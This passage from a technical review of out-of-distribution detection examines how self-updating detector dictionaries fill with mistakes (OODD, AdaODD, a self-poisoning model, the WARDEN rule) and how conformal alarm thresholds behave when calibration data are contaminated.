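Without the novelty rule, the toothbrush gain took about 13 corrections and the metal nut gain about 20, but six other products lost between 0.9 and 4.7 points. With the rule, five of the six lost almost nothing. The sixth, grid, still lost 3.1 points, and Abbas and colleagues could not explain why.

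The gains were larger when the dictionary started with only ten normal images. Twelve of the 15 products improved, and corrections closed a median of 66% of the gap to the full dictionary. Metal nuts went from 67.7% to 92.7% after an average of 42 reviews, better than the uncorrected full dictionary. Screws reached only 67.1% after 90 reviews.

Adding normal patches produced the entire gain. On toothbrushes, an average of 7.5 false-alarm corrections achieved as much as the complete procedure, while deleting entries after missed defects lowered AUROC by 1.3 points. Deletion had little chance to help because every dictionary in the study started clean. The entries closest to a missed defect were legitimate normal patches, and removing them made other normal images look abnormal. The experiment supports using reviewers to correct false alarms on rare valid products, but it doesn't test whether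 they can remove stored defects.

The number of corrections also understates the work involved. In the simulation, the reviewer saw only misjudged images, but a factory would first have to find them. Inspectors may notice false alarms when they check flagged parts, but a missed defect goes unnoticed until someone examines the accepted part.

Finally, the simulated reviewer never made a mistake. If a real reviewer called a defective part normal, the system could add up to 784 patches to a dictionary that may start with only 78. The novelty rule would probably increase the proportion of defect patches among those added, because it rejects the part's ordinary patches and keeps the unfamiliar ones, including the defect. Abbas and colleagues recognise that errors do the most harm when the dictionary is small, and they want a trial with real inspectors to measure the error rate before anyone relies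 on the method with small dictionaries.

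## When does a dictionary that updates itself fill with mistakes?

In the study by Abbas and colleagues, a person decides what to correct in the dictionary. OODD, the detector by Yang and colleagues, adds entries while it runs, and nobody checks them. Adding entries during use lets it learn about kinds of OOD input its builder never anticipated, but it can also store ID images, which then cause false alarms.

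### How OODD fills its dictionary

OODD works in four steps:

1. Before the detector goes into use, the builder takes four random crops of each training image and keeps the one that the classifier is most confident about. The most confident half of these crops in each class become the ID dictionary, which never changes.
2. For each test image, the detector finds the cosine with the k-th closest entry in the ID dictionary. This is the image's familiarity.
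3. The OOD dictionary is a priority queue, a list with a fixed number of places, sorted by familiarity. Once it is full, a new image gets in only if it is less familiar than the most familiar entry, which then drops out.
4. The final score is, as before, the image's familiarity minus its cosine with an entry in the OOD dictionary, in this case the fifth-closest.

Suppose a queue has three places, filled by entries with familiarities of 0.30, 0.35 and 0.42. An image with a familiarity of 0.38 replaces the entry at 0.42, but an image at 0.80 is not added. Real queues have 128 places for CIFAR-10, 512 for CIFAR-100 and 2,048 for ImageNet. Low-confidence crops of the ID training images stand in for OOD images until real ones arrive.

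The dictionary helps by lowering the scores of OOD images that resemble those it has stored. The frog from the earlier example scored 0.50. A house number with a familiarity of 0.60 and a cosine of 0.45 with its fifth-closest OOD entry scores 0.15. Once the dictionary has stored five similar house numbers, that cosine might rise to 0.85, which would lower the house number's score to −0.25 and widen the gap between it and the frog from 0.35 to 0.75.

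### Gains on the benchmarks

The table compares the FPR95 of OODD and an ordinary kNN detector when both use the same network. ImageNet-200 is a version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

| ID data | kNN, near OOD | OODD, near OOD | kNN, far OOD | OODD, far OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 34.0% | 36.0% | 24.3% | 17.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 61.2% | 57.0% | 53.7% | 24.7% |
| ImageNet-200 | 60.2% | 53.7% | 27.3% | 20.9% |
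| ImageNet-1K | 70.9% | 71.4% | 34.1% | 27.6% |

OODD clearly improves the detection of far-OOD images, but it does slightly worse than kNN on two of the four near-OOD collections. The gains also depend on the kind of OOD image. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, FPR95 fell from 51.8% to 9.4% on house numbers but only from 60.7% to 50.6% on scenes. This is probably because house numbers look much alike, so a few stored ones help detect the rest.

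The queue accounts for most of the improvement. On ImageNet-200, adding only the queue to a plain detector reduced FPR95 on far-OOD images from 30.4% to 21.5%, while selecting the best crops for the ID dictionary reduced it to 27.0%.

Yang and colleagues also tested OODD on OOD images that change over time. They ran the detector on textures, scenes and house numbers in sequence, using three different orders. The average FPR95 was between 35.9% and 37.9%, compared with 55.3% without OODD. OODD improved detection of each collection most when that collection came first. The queue keeps the least familiar images from all those processed so far, so entries from an earlier collection can block those from a later one.

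The paper also reports that detection gets worse when the queue is very long, because more ID images accumulate in it. Its theoretical argument for the method requires the share of genuine OOD entries to be above a certain level, and that share depends partly on how many OOD images arrive.

### Two similar designs

*Model-free Test Time Adaptation for Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced AdaODD, which keeps ID and OOD entries in one store. The store starts with the training vectors, each with a weight of 1. An input's distance score is the average distance to its k nearest entries, with each distance multiplied by the entry's weight. If the score is well above the alarm threshold, the input enters the store as OOD, with a weight of 5 for CIFAR-10 or 10 for ImageNet. If the score is well below the threshold, the input enters as ID with a weight of 1.

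The high weight makes inputs near stored OOD entries look farther away than they are. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the average FPR95 over five OOD collections from 30.8% for kNN to 7.2%. But it also makes ID inputs look farther away when they are near an entry wrongly stored as OOD. Suppose a frog's 50 nearest entries are all 0.4 away, so its score, the average distance, is 0.4, and the threshold is 0.6. If ten of those entries are replaced by frogs wrongly stored as OOD at a distance of 0.3, each of the ten counts as 0.3 × 5 = 1.5. The score rises to 0.62, and the detector wrongly flags the frog as OOD.

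AdaODD can create a feedback loop because its stored entries affect the score used to choose new ones. For CIFAR-10, a safety margin slows this down. An input must score 1.5 times the threshold to be stored as OOD, which is 0.9 in this example, so the frog at 0.62 is not stored. For ImageNet there is no margin, so every input is stored as either ID or OOD, including the 5% of ID inputs that the original threshold wrongly flags as OOD.

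Zhang and colleagues also tried a different score, which compares an input's distance to ID entries with its distance to OOD entries. Its AUROC was 99.8% with genuine OOD examples supplied in advance, but 1.8% with examples the detector had collected itself. They attribute the failure to wrongly stored examples and the lack of any OOD examples at the start. But random mistakes would push AUROC towards 50%, and 1.8% means the ranking was almost perfectly reversed, so the way the score was built must have contributed too.

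The other design applies OODD's idea to graphs, such as molecules represented as atoms and bonds. In *Graph Out-of-Distribution Detection via Test-Time Calibration with Dual Dynamic Dictionaries* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the detector updates both an ID and an OOD dictionary, filling them with artificial graphs made by blending test graphs. Its AUROC averaged 85.3% over ten pairs of collections, compared with 76.9% for an earlier method that also adapts during use. Hou and colleagues tested the dictionaries separately on four of the pairs, and found that either one alone helped but both together did best. The method concentrates on graphs near the boundary between ID and OOD, where a detector's initial classifications are most likely to be wrong.

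### An equation for the share of mistakes

*Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Balachandran, 2026) models how mistakes accumulate in a dictionary that updates itself. The model tracks the dictionary's impurity, which is the share of entries that don't belong there. In an OOD dictionary, these are ID inputs.

Suppose a dictionary has n entries, of which m are wrong, so its impurity is ρ = m/n. The next batch of inputs adds s entries, of which w are wrong. The new impurity is (m + w)/(n + s). Subtracting the old impurity gives

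change in ρ = s/(n + s) · (w/s − ρ).

Impurity therefore rises whenever the share of mistakes among the new entries, w/s, exceeds the share already in the dictionary. If 20 of 100 entries are wrong and a batch adds ten new entries, five of them wrong, impurity rises by 10/110 × (50% − 20%) = 2.7 points, to 22.7%.

The share of mistakes among new entries may itself depend on the impurity. If the detector consults the OOD dictionary when it decides what to add, a stored frog makes other frogs look more OOD and more likely to be added. Balachandran represents this with a straight line. If q is the expected share of mistakes among new entries, then

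q = a + bρ.

Here, a is the share of mistakes that the detector would make with a perfectly clean dictionary, and b measures the feedback from mistakes already in it. Impurity stops changing when q = ρ. If b is below 1, this happens at

ρ* = a/(1 − b),

or at 100% if the formula gives more than that. It resembles the spread of an infection. The direct mistakes contribute a, the mistakes they cause contribute ab, the next round contributes ab², and the total is a/(1 − b). If b is 1 or more, the rounds don't shrink, and the dictionary eventually fills entirely with mistakes even if a is tiny.

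Balachandran fitted a and b separately for four shares of OOD inputs in the stream. The last two columns follow from the formula.

| OOD share of inputs | a | b | Impurity without feedback | Impurity with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.94 | 0.03 | 94% | 97% |
| 5% | 0.51 | 0.42 | 51% | 88% |
| 10% | 0.17 | 0.77 | 17% | 74% |
| 50% | 0.02 | 0.90 | 2% | 20% |

(The last figure is sensitive to rounding in a and b, and could be anywhere from 14% to 26%.)

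The dictionary has the highest share of wrong entries when OOD inputs are rarest. When 1% of inputs are OOD, feedback adds only three percentage points, because 94% of new entries would be wrong even without it. At 10%, feedback more than quadruples the share of wrong entries. At 50%, feedback multiplies that share by ten, but most entries are still correct because direct mistakes are so rare.

### Why a quota is dangerous when OOD inputs are rare

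The detectors in the model add a fixed share of every batch, whether or not it contains any OOD inputs. If they add the 10% that look most OOD and only 1% of inputs are OOD, at least 90% of the entries must be wrong, however good the score is, because there is only one OOD input for every ten entries added. If 5% of inputs are OOD, at least half the entries must be wrong. These minimums are close to the fitted values of a, 0.94 and 0.51, so adding a fixed share seems to explain most of the direct mistakes when few inputs are OOD.

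The share of mistakes is higher when OOD inputs arrive in bursts. Suppose 5% of inputs are OOD, but they all arrive together and fill one batch in every 20. The detector can add only a tenth of that batch, and everything it adds from the other 19 batches is wrong. The share of mistakes is then 95% instead of 50%. Bursts are common, for example when a camera gets dirty or a new product reaches an inspection line.

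A nearly empty dictionary takes on the composition of its first few batches, so an ID-only start can fill it with mistakes almost at once. A large dictionary's impurity changes slowly, and strong feedback slows its recovery further. If each batch replaces seven random entries out of 2,048, the distance to the resting point halves in about 210 batches when b is 0.03, but takes about 2,000 batches when b is 0.90.

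As long as b is below 1, the resting point doesn't depend on how clean the dictionary was at the start. *Efficient Test-time Adaptation through Candidate Verification and Divergence Shifts* (2026) reports a related experiment with classifiers, in which the memory started with every stored example in the wrong class. By the end of the stream, 66% of the entries were correct with one encoder and 73% with another. But every input in that test belonged to one of the classes, so there were always correct examples to store, whereas an OOD dictionary has none to add during an ID-only period.

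### Tests on 96 combinations of data and encoder

Balachandran tested the model on 96 combinations of encoder, ID data and OOD data. The encoders included image classifiers, public image encoders such as DINOv2 and CLIP, a text model and a document model. OOD inputs made up 1%, 5%, 10% or 50% of each stream and arrived in random order or in bursts. The study compared each adaptive detector with a frozen version of itself.

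In bursty streams with at most 10% OOD inputs, the detector with an OOD dictionary lost an average of 16.3 points of AUROC, and more than 90% of its dictionary entries were ID. At 1% OOD, all 96 combinations got worse, one of them by 41 points. When Balachandran repeated the tests with new random seeds, 84% of the runs got worse and the average loss was 11.4 points, so the damage is common but its average size is uncertain.

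A detector that adds the most familiar inputs to its in-distribution (ID) dictionary lost only 2.6 points. This fits the argument about quotas, because when nearly all inputs are ID, the most familiar ones are almost always ID.

Balachandran varied the quota in 12 of the combinations, using bursty streams with 1% or 5% OOD inputs. The next table shows the results.

| Share of each batch added | AUROC loss, OOD dictionary | Runs that got worse, OOD dictionary | AUROC loss, ID dictionary |
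|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.2 points | 61% | −0.1 points |
| 10% | 15.1 points | 79% | 0.2 points |
| 20% | 28.6 points | 92% | 1.0 points |
| 30% | 30.7 points | 92% | 1.4 points |
| 50% | 36.7 points | 99% | 1.9 points |

A larger quota did more damage, as expected when too few OOD inputs arrive to fill it. Even with the smallest quota, the OOD dictionary lost 8.2 points.

Part of the 16.3-point loss may come from the score itself rather than from mistakes in the dictionary. Balachandran also reports that, on these features, comparing inputs with an OOD dictionary hurt detection even when the dictionary was clean.

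### How strong is the feedback?

The evidence for feedback is weaker than the evidence that quotas do damage. Balachandran fitted one line to all 4.3 million additions to the OOD dictionaries and found a slope of 0.947, just below the critical value of 1. The paper calls this class of detectors "near-critical by design".

But combining different streams in one fit can produce such a slope without any feedback. Each stream tends to settle where the share of new mistakes equals the impurity. A stream with 1% OOD inputs might settle with both at 97%, and one with 50% might settle with both at 20%. A line through these points has a slope of exactly 1, even if impurity has no effect on new mistakes in either stream. Balachandran recognises that the slope comes from the fixed quota, not the encoders, which is why the separate fits for each OOD share are more informative.

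Bursts can also inflate the separate slopes. During a long ID-only period, all new entries are wrong, so impurity rises steadily. It falls when a burst of OOD inputs arrives, because the new entries are then correct. Impurity and new mistakes therefore rise and fall together, since both depend on which inputs are arriving. As a result, b may partly measure the timing of the bursts instead of feedback.

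The paper's strongest claims about thresholds also need qualifying:

- No combination of data and encoder had a slope of 1 or more, so the experiments never reached the regime in which any mistake, however rare, eventually takes over the dictionary.
- Balachandran argues that the dictionaries should fill completely even with slopes below 1. But the paper's own combined fits give resting points of about 85% to 87% for the two groups of image encoders and for text, and only the document fit reaches 100%.
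- The paper reports that its predicted critical OOD share matched the measured one in all 96 combinations. It defines this as the lowest share at which at least half the dictionary is wrong. Since impurity is highest when OOD inputs are rarest, the answer will usually be 1%, the lowest share tested. A match within a factor of about three is therefore weak evidence for the theory.

### Does the same thing happen to OODD?

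Balachandran treats OODD as a detector that adds a fixed share of each batch and whose dictionary influences later additions. The paper by Yang and colleagues describes a different rule, in which an input's familiarity depends only on the fixed ID dictionary. Wrong entries in the OOD dictionary therefore can't make it easier for other ID images to enter, so the rule lacks the feedback that b is supposed to measure in the equation.

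The method also has no fixed quota of new entries once the queue is full. The queue keeps the least familiar images seen so far, regardless of the order in which they arrived. During a long ID-only period, an image enters the queue only if it is less familiar than one already there. In Balachandran's version, new entries push out the oldest ones, so an ID-only period can replace every genuine OOD entry.

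OODD's queue can still fill with mistakes if it is too long for the number of OOD images that arrive. Suppose 1% of inputs are OOD and the queue has 2,048 places. Leaving aside the crops it started with, we can count how clean it could possibly be:

| Inputs seen | OOD inputs seen | Lowest possible impurity |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 95% |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 51% |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 0% |

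The queue can become cleaner over time because it gets more selective, but only if the OOD images are less familiar than the least familiar ID images. Near-OOD images often don't meet this condition.

Yang and colleagues ran one test in the first row's range, using 100 OOD images mixed randomly with 10,000 ID images. AUROC settled to similar values however they initialised the dictionary. If they used their usual queue length for ImageNet-200, at most 5% of the entries could have been OOD images from the stream, so detection stayed stable even with a very impure dictionary. One possible reason is that the mistakes were spread evenly over the ID classes and lowered the scores of all ID images by similar amounts, which left the ranking largely intact. However, the test compared ways of initialising the dictionary, so the stable results don't show that a dictionary this impure was useful.

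Neither paper shows how OODD would behave in a bursty stream where OOD inputs are rare. Yang and colleagues' test with changing OOD collections had no long ID-only periods. Balachandran tested streams that did, but with a different rule and with features rescaled so that ID data varied about equally in all directions. A fair test would run OODD's queue on Balachandran's streams. Until someone does that, the 16.3-point loss is a reason to be cautious about fixed quotas, but it shouldn't be taken as an estimate of how much OODD would lose.

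AdaODD also differs from the version Balachandran tested, because it uses absolute thresholds instead of a quota and stores suspected OOD inputs as well as ID ones. But its earlier entries affect what it stores next, so the concern about feedback applies to it more directly than to OODD.

### Thresholds and other ways to choose entries

A detector can avoid a quota by storing only inputs whose scores pass a fixed threshold. *DynProto* (2026) does this, with a separate store for each ID class. When a store is full, each new entry replaces the oldest one, on the assumption that recent inputs are the most relevant.

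This avoids forced additions, but the rarity of OOD inputs remains a problem. If a share π of the inputs is OOD, and the threshold admits a share f of the ID inputs and a share d of the OOD inputs, then the impurity of the new entries is

f(1 − π) / ( f(1 − π) + dπ ).

Suppose the detector stores every input that triggers an ordinary alarm, with a false-alarm rate f of 5% and a detection rate d of 80%. If half the inputs are OOD, only 6% of the new entries are wrong. If 1% are OOD, 86% of the new entries are wrong, even without a quota or feedback. A much stricter threshold, with f = 0.1% and d = 40%, would reduce that 86% to 20%.

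Separating ID from OOD inputs is harder still if the ID images have changed since training, for example because of snow or camera noise. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with heavily corrupted images in *Mitigating the ID-OOD Tradeoff in Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation*. Even the best possible threshold, found using the correct labels, sorted only 60% to 76% of images correctly into ID and OOD.

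Admission rules that are too strict cause a different problem. *Towards Purified Multi-Label Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes "cache saturation", in which early entries dominate a classifier's memory because later ones rarely qualify. To counter this, it lowers the priority of entries as they age. OODD's queue could have a similar problem, since a very unfamiliar image can stay in it indefinitely. Replacing the oldest entries solves this but makes the dictionary vulnerable to long periods when only ID images arrive.

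A detector can also limit the harm from a wrongly selected input. *TINS* (2026) extends NegLabel's list of negative words with words learned from suspected OOD images. An unusual ID image mistaken for OOD could add a word close to an ID class name, like "puppy" in the earlier example, so TINS keeps the learned words away from the ID classes. It also has to control the length of the list, because each extra negative word slightly lowers the scores of ID images.

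Even the initial entries can contaminate the dictionary. *DCAC* (2026) warns that filling a dictionary with crops of ID training images, as OODD does, may put ID examples in it. Starting with OOD images from an unrelated collection could also be worse than starting empty. For OODD itself, starting with the crops made little difference. On ImageNet-200, its FPR95 on far OOD images was 20.9% with the crops and 21.5% with an empty dictionary.

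### Adding entries only on frozen evidence

Balachandran proposes a stricter rule called WARDEN. Before the detector goes into use, the builder sets aside a reserve of 1,500 ID examples that never changes. WARDEN compares each new input with this reserve and never consults the OOD dictionary when deciding what to add. For each input, it computes

p = (1 + number of reserve examples at least as unusual) / 1,501,

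which statisticians call a conformal p-value. A small p means that the input is more unusual than nearly all the ID examples. WARDEN then converts p into a measure of evidence, e = 0.1 · p^(−0.9), which grows as p shrinks.

WARDEN applies the rule to batches of 64 inputs. It can add s of them only if each has an e of at least 640/s. The highest possible e is about 72, for an input more unusual than everything in the reserve. Since 640/8 = 80 and 640/9 ≈ 71, WARDEN can't add anything unless at least nine of the 64 inputs have an e at or very near this maximum.

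Because of this, the rule should leave the dictionary practically empty when OOD inputs are rare and arrive in random order. If 1% of inputs are OOD, a batch of 64 contains fewer than one on average. During a burst, a batch may contain enough of them to qualify.

WARDEN breaks the feedback loop because a wrong entry can't affect the evidence for later ones. In Balachandran's main experiments, wrong entries never made up more than 11.1% of its dictionary, compared with over 90% for the detector with a quota. That maximum may come from a dictionary with only the minimum number of entries, since one wrong entry among nine is 11.1%. In the repeat with new seeds, six runs exceeded 11.1%, all with dictionaries of fewer than ten entries.

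WARDEN also removes the quota, so the comparison doesn't show how much of this improvement comes from breaking the feedback loop. At 1% OOD, feedback added only three points of impurity, so removing the quota must matter far more there. A detector with a fixed quota and frozen evidence would have separated the two effects, but the main comparison didn't include one.

The theory also guarantees less than the measured impurity suggests. It limits wrong additions to an average of 0.62 per batch, whatever the dictionary contains, so the limit on impurity depends on how many entries the detector adds. In the long run, impurity stays below about 10% if the detector adds an average of six entries per batch, but the limit rises to 89% if it adds only 0.7.

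### A clean dictionary that adds nothing

WARDEN keeps its dictionary clean but doesn't detect more OOD inputs. It ranks inputs by the original kNN score, so its AUROC is the same as the frozen detector's by design. It uses the dictionary only to decide which inputs to flag. WARDEN divides its permitted false alarms equally between the kNN score and a second test, which measures how close an input is to the dictionary.

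In 3,840 runs, the second test produced a median increase of zero in the share of OOD inputs caught. Using all the permitted false alarms for the kNN score would have raised that share by a median of 11 percentage points. For the features in this study, a builder would do better to leave out the dictionary. The benchmark gains of Yang and colleagues show that a dictionary can help elsewhere, but nobody has yet shown such gains under a rule as strict as WARDEN's.

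Balachandran also ran a stress test in which OOD inputs were made gradually more similar to ID ones. WARDEN's dictionary stayed almost perfectly clean and its false-alarm rate didn't rise, as the theory predicts. But the share of OOD inputs it caught fell from 61.5% to 0.4%. The guarantee protects the dictionary from ID inputs, but it doesn't help the detector recognise OOD inputs that look like ID ones. The test altered the feature vectors directly, so it doesn't show how easily someone could achieve the same effect with real images or documents.

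All of this depends on the reserve coming from the same source as the ID inputs that arrive during use. Balachandran's experiments met this condition because the reserve was drawn from held-out test data. A builder usually has only older data, and if ordinary inputs have changed since it was collected, more of them will look unusual compared with the reserve and enter the dictionary by mistake.

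## Can the alarm threshold be trusted when the calibration data are contaminated?

WARDEN's reserve is a calibration set, the kind of data other detectors use to set the alarm threshold. A detector needs a threshold to make decisions, and a good ranking doesn't supply one. If every score doubled, AUROC would stay the same, but the old threshold would trigger many more alarms. On the steel images, the filter DT20 improved the ranking of patches but did worse than the unfiltered dictionary at a fixed threshold. According to *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026), builders usually can't tell what false-alarm rate a score threshold will produce until the detector is in use.

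### Turning a score into a p-value

The conformal p-values that WARDEN uses to admit entries can also set the alarm threshold. With m calibration examples, the p-value of an input with score s is

p = (1 + number of calibration scores ≥ s) / (m + 1).

The detector flags an input if p is at most α, the false-alarm rate the builder will accept. With m = 99 calibration scores and α = 5%, it flags an input only if at most four of those scores are at least as high as the input's, because (1 + 4)/100 = 5%.

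This limits false alarms because the score of an ID input from the same source as the 99 calibration examples is equally likely to hold any rank from 1 to 100. The detector flags the input only if its score is among the five highest, which has a 5% chance of happening. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (Araz and Spannowsky, 2026) proves the general case with the same argument about ranks, without assuming anything about the shape of the score distribution or the quality of the detector.

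Even a detector that gave random scores would keep its false-alarm rate at 5%, but it would catch only 5% of OOD inputs. *ConformalGuard* (2026), which deals with malicious email, likewise points out that conformal p-values only show where to put the threshold and don't improve a detector's ability to tell inputs apart.

The 5% is an average over all the calibration sets the builder might have drawn. With 99 examples, the rate for a single set typically differs from 5% by about two percentage points. With 999, the typical difference is 0.7 points.

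The false-alarm rate is an average over different kinds of ID input. Araz and Spannowsky simulated six groups with different scores and calibrated them together. The p-values looked correct overall, but their average ranged from 0.33 in one group to 0.66 in another, when it should have been 0.5 in each. Calibrating each group separately fixed this, but every group then needs enough calibration examples of its own.

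### Five OOD examples among 99

Suppose that five of the 99 calibration examples are OOD and have extremely high scores. Any input that scores lower than all five has at least five calibration scores above it, so its p-value is at least (1 + 5)/100 = 6%, and a detector with a 5% limit never flags it.

Fewer than five such examples make the detector more cautious without silencing it completely:

| Extreme OOD examples among 99 | False-alarm rate at a 5% limit |
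|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% |
| 1 | 4.0% |
| 2 | 3.1% |
| 3 | 2.1% |
| 4 | 1.0% |
| 5 | 0% |

Contamination that raises the threshold lowers the false-alarm rate but also lets more OOD inputs through. In simulated physics data, Araz and Spannowsky found that 5% contamination reduced the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.9%.

Bashari and colleagues worked out when contamination has this effect. If the calibration set has n₀ ID examples and n₁ OOD examples, they proved that

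false-alarm rate ≤ α − n₁/(n₀ + 1) · (1 − α − F),

where F is the average share of the OOD calibration scores that lie at or below the threshold. The guarantee survives if F is less than 1 − α, which means that OOD examples exceed the threshold more often than the α the builder allows for ID inputs. Any reasonably accurate detector should meet this condition, unless someone has chosen the OOD examples to defeat it. In the example with five extreme scores, the threshold sits at the lowest of the five, so F is 1/5 and the limit is about 1%. The actual rate is 0%.

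If the OOD examples have unusually low scores instead, F is 1 and the limit rises above α, but only to 5.3% in a set with five OOD and 94 ID examples. An attacker who can add a few calibration examples can therefore do far more harm by hiding OOD inputs than by causing false alarms.

This reasoning applies only to contamination of the calibration set. Araz and Spannowsky warn that it can fail if bad data also enter the score's training set. Bashari and colleagues contaminated both the training data and the calibration set in their experiments, and the false-alarm rate still stayed below its target.

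### Why removing the highest scores goes wrong

One repair, which Bashari and colleagues call Naive-Trim, is to guess how many calibration examples are OOD and delete that many of the highest scores. This can break the guarantee because some ID examples also have high scores, and deleting them lowers the threshold too far.

Suppose again that five of 99 examples are OOD, but only three of them have extreme scores and the other two have ordinary ones. The five highest scores then belong to three OOD examples and two ID ones.

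| Examples removed | False-alarm rate at a 5% limit |
|---|---|
| None | 2.1% |
| The five highest scores | 6.3% |
| Only the three OOD examples among those five | 4.2% |
| All five OOD examples | 4.2% |

The last two rates are below 5% because p-values from a small set can only change in steps. The builder correctly guessed that five examples were OOD, but the false-alarm rate still exceeded the limit. If none of the 99 examples had been OOD, deleting the five highest scores would have raised the rate to 9%.

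Label-Trim, Bashari and colleagues' method, follows the third row. A person checks the examples with the highest scores, and the method removes only those that turn out to be OOD. The checked ID examples stay in the set, so their high scores keep the threshold from dropping.

The proof is complicated because Label-Trim reveals the labels of only some examples, so the ID examples are no longer interchangeable with a new input. Bashari and colleagues address this by comparing Label-Trim with a hypothetical version that includes the new input in the labelling. They show that the false-alarm rate exceeds α by at most 1/(n₀ + 1), as long as any remaining OOD examples tend to score high. The theorem allows at most α(m + 1) labels, which is 50 for 2,500 examples and a 2% limit.

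### What 50 labels achieve

Bashari and colleagues tested these methods on three tabular datasets and six image tasks, usually with a budget of 50 labels. The image tasks used CIFAR-10 as ID data and 3,000 calibration images. The next table shows results for the task with house numbers as OOD images and a false-alarm limit of 1%. Its detection rates are calculated from the relative figures in the paper.

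| Calibration set | False alarms / detections, 1% contamination (images) | 3% contamination | 5% contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 0.8% / 27% | 0.4% / 19% | 0.2% / 14% |
| Naive-Trim | 1.6% / 43% | 2.5% / 51% | 3.3% / 56% |
| Label-Trim | 1.0% / 32% | 0.9% / 31% | 0.7% / 26% |
| Every OOD image removed | 1.0% / 32% | 1.0% / 32% | 0.9% / 30% |

With 5% contamination and no cleaning, the detector missed more than half of the house numbers it would have caught with a clean calibration set. Label-Trim recovered about three-quarters of the loss, even though the set contained about 150 OOD images and the reviewer looked at only 50 images. Naive-Trim caught the most house numbers, but only by raising false alarms at more than three times the allowed rate, even though it was given the exact contamination rate.

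At a 1% false-alarm limit, the theorem would have allowed only 30 labels for 3,000 images, but the false-alarm rate stayed within the limit anyway. Label-Trim helps most when the limit is lower than the contamination rate, because OOD examples mainly affect the highest calibration scores. At a limit of 10%, a few extreme scores matter much less.

Using the 50 labels to build a small clean calibration set worked badly. Bashari and colleagues labelled 50 random examples and kept only the ID ones. With 50 calibration examples, the lowest possible p-value is 1/51, just under 2%, so the detector could never raise an alarm at a 1% limit. At a 2% limit, it could raise one only if at least 49 of the 50 examples were ID, which is unlikely when 5% of the pool is OOD.

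Small calibration sets are an even greater problem when a detector screens many inputs. At a 5% limit, 200 ID inputs produce ten false alarms on average. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. For 200 inputs, it finds the largest i for which the i-th smallest p-value is at most (i/200) · q, where q is the permitted share, and flags the i inputs with the smallest p-values. With q = 10%, a single OOD input among 200 needs a p-value of at most 0.05%, which requires at least 1,999 calibration examples. If there are ten OOD inputs, p-values of at most 0.5% for all ten are enough, which requires only 199 examples.

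### Combining a small clean set with a large dirty one

The paper on Label-Trim left open how to combine a small verified set with a large contaminated one safely. Bashari, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *General Synthetic-Powered Inference*, offer an answer called GESPI. It flags an input in either of two cases:

- The verified set alone gives a p-value of at most α.
- Both sets together give a p-value of at most α, and the verified set alone gives one of at most α + ε.

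The builder chooses ε, the extra false-alarm rate they would tolerate if the large set is misleading. In both cases, an alarm requires a p-value of at most α + ε from the verified set, so the false-alarm rate can't exceed α + ε, whatever the large set contains.

For example, 20 verified examples can't give a p-value below 1/21, or 4.8%, so on their own they can't flag any input at a 1% limit. With ε = 4%, GESPI can flag an input that is more unusual than all 20 if the combined set also gives it a p-value of at most 1%. The false-alarm rate is then at most 4.8% if the large set is bad, and should be close to 1% or lower if it is good.

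In the outlier-detection experiments, GESPI first removed the most suspicious 2.5% of examples from the large set. On the shuttle data, its detection rate came close to that of a method that had every label. However, the guarantee was loose. With a target of 15% and ε = 10%, the proven limit on the chance of at least one false alarm in a batch was 25%.

### When trimming without labels can work

Wang (2026), in *When Does Trimming Help Conformal Prediction?*, analyses trimming more generally, including rules that use a different score to decide what to remove. Trimming doesn't restore the clean data. It produces a new mixture, and the share of contamination in that mixture is

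r·d / ( (1 − r)·c + r·d ),

where r is the original contamination rate, c the share of clean examples that the rule keeps, and d the share of contaminated ones that it keeps. If r is 20%, c is 95% and d is 10%, contamination falls to 2.6%. If the rule keeps 95% of both kinds, contamination stays at 20%, however many examples the rule removes.

Trimming can also raise the false-alarm rate on clean data. If the rule tends to remove clean examples with high alarm scores, the threshold drops. Naive-Trim is the extreme case because it trims by the alarm score itself. If it removes the top 5% of a large clean set and the builder then sets a 5% limit on the rest, the false-alarm rate is 9.75%. Removing 5% of clean examples for reasons unrelated to their alarm scores would leave the rate at 5%. A good trimming rule therefore has to separate clean from contaminated examples without tending to remove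 the clean ones with high alarm scores.

In Wang's simulations, a model predicts a range for an unknown number and aims to include the true value 90% of the time. A miss corresponds to a false alarm. In the main simulation, 20% of the calibration examples came from elsewhere and had unusually small errors, which made the ranges too narrow. If all of those examples fall inside their ranges, the 90% target implies that 87.5% of clean cases will too, and Wang measured 87.1%. Removing about 1% of the clean examples and nearly all the contaminated ones raised the share of clean cases covered to 89.5%, close to the 89.8% from clean calibration. A stricter rule that removed 5% of the clean examples reached only 88.6%, because almost no contamination was left to remove and the extra trimming distorted the clean data.

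With more realistic data, trimming had almost no effect. Wang used census records from California as the clean data and records from Texas, New York and Florida as contamination. The model classified people by employment status and could list more than one possible answer. The target was again to include the right answer 90% of the time. Trimming based on three common outlier scores removed records from all four states at nearly the same rate, and it never changed the share of lists that included the right answer by more than 0.05 percentage points. That share was already close to 90% before trimming, so the contamination had done little harm.

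A builder can't tell from contaminated data alone which of these situations applies. Wang shows how to certify a trimmed calibration set, but the certificate requires independent information, such as a separate sample with verified labels.

### A threshold that has gone stale

Even a clean calibration set can give the wrong threshold if ID inputs have changed since it was collected. In the study that introduced WARDEN, Balachandran set a threshold on ID training data, aiming for a false-alarm rate of 10%, but the rate on ID test data was 19.4%. A threshold set on held-out test data gave a rate of 10.0%.

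The feature vectors of the test data had a different spread from those of the training data. Shifting the calibration data to match the test average didn't help. Correcting both the average and the spread using labels closed about 75% of the gap, but estimating the same correction from the unlabelled stream closed only about 38%.

*Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (2026) reports a similar problem for detectors of AI-generated text and images. Thresholds calibrated for a 1% false-alarm rate on web text or everyday photographs did not reliably keep that rate in tests on other material, including Python code and chest X-rays.

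*ConformalGuard* gives an upper bound of α + v on the false-alarm rate, where v is the total variation distance between the old and new ID data (the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources give to any event). Balachandran's increase in the false-alarm rate from 10% to 19.4% therefore requires v to be at least 0.094.

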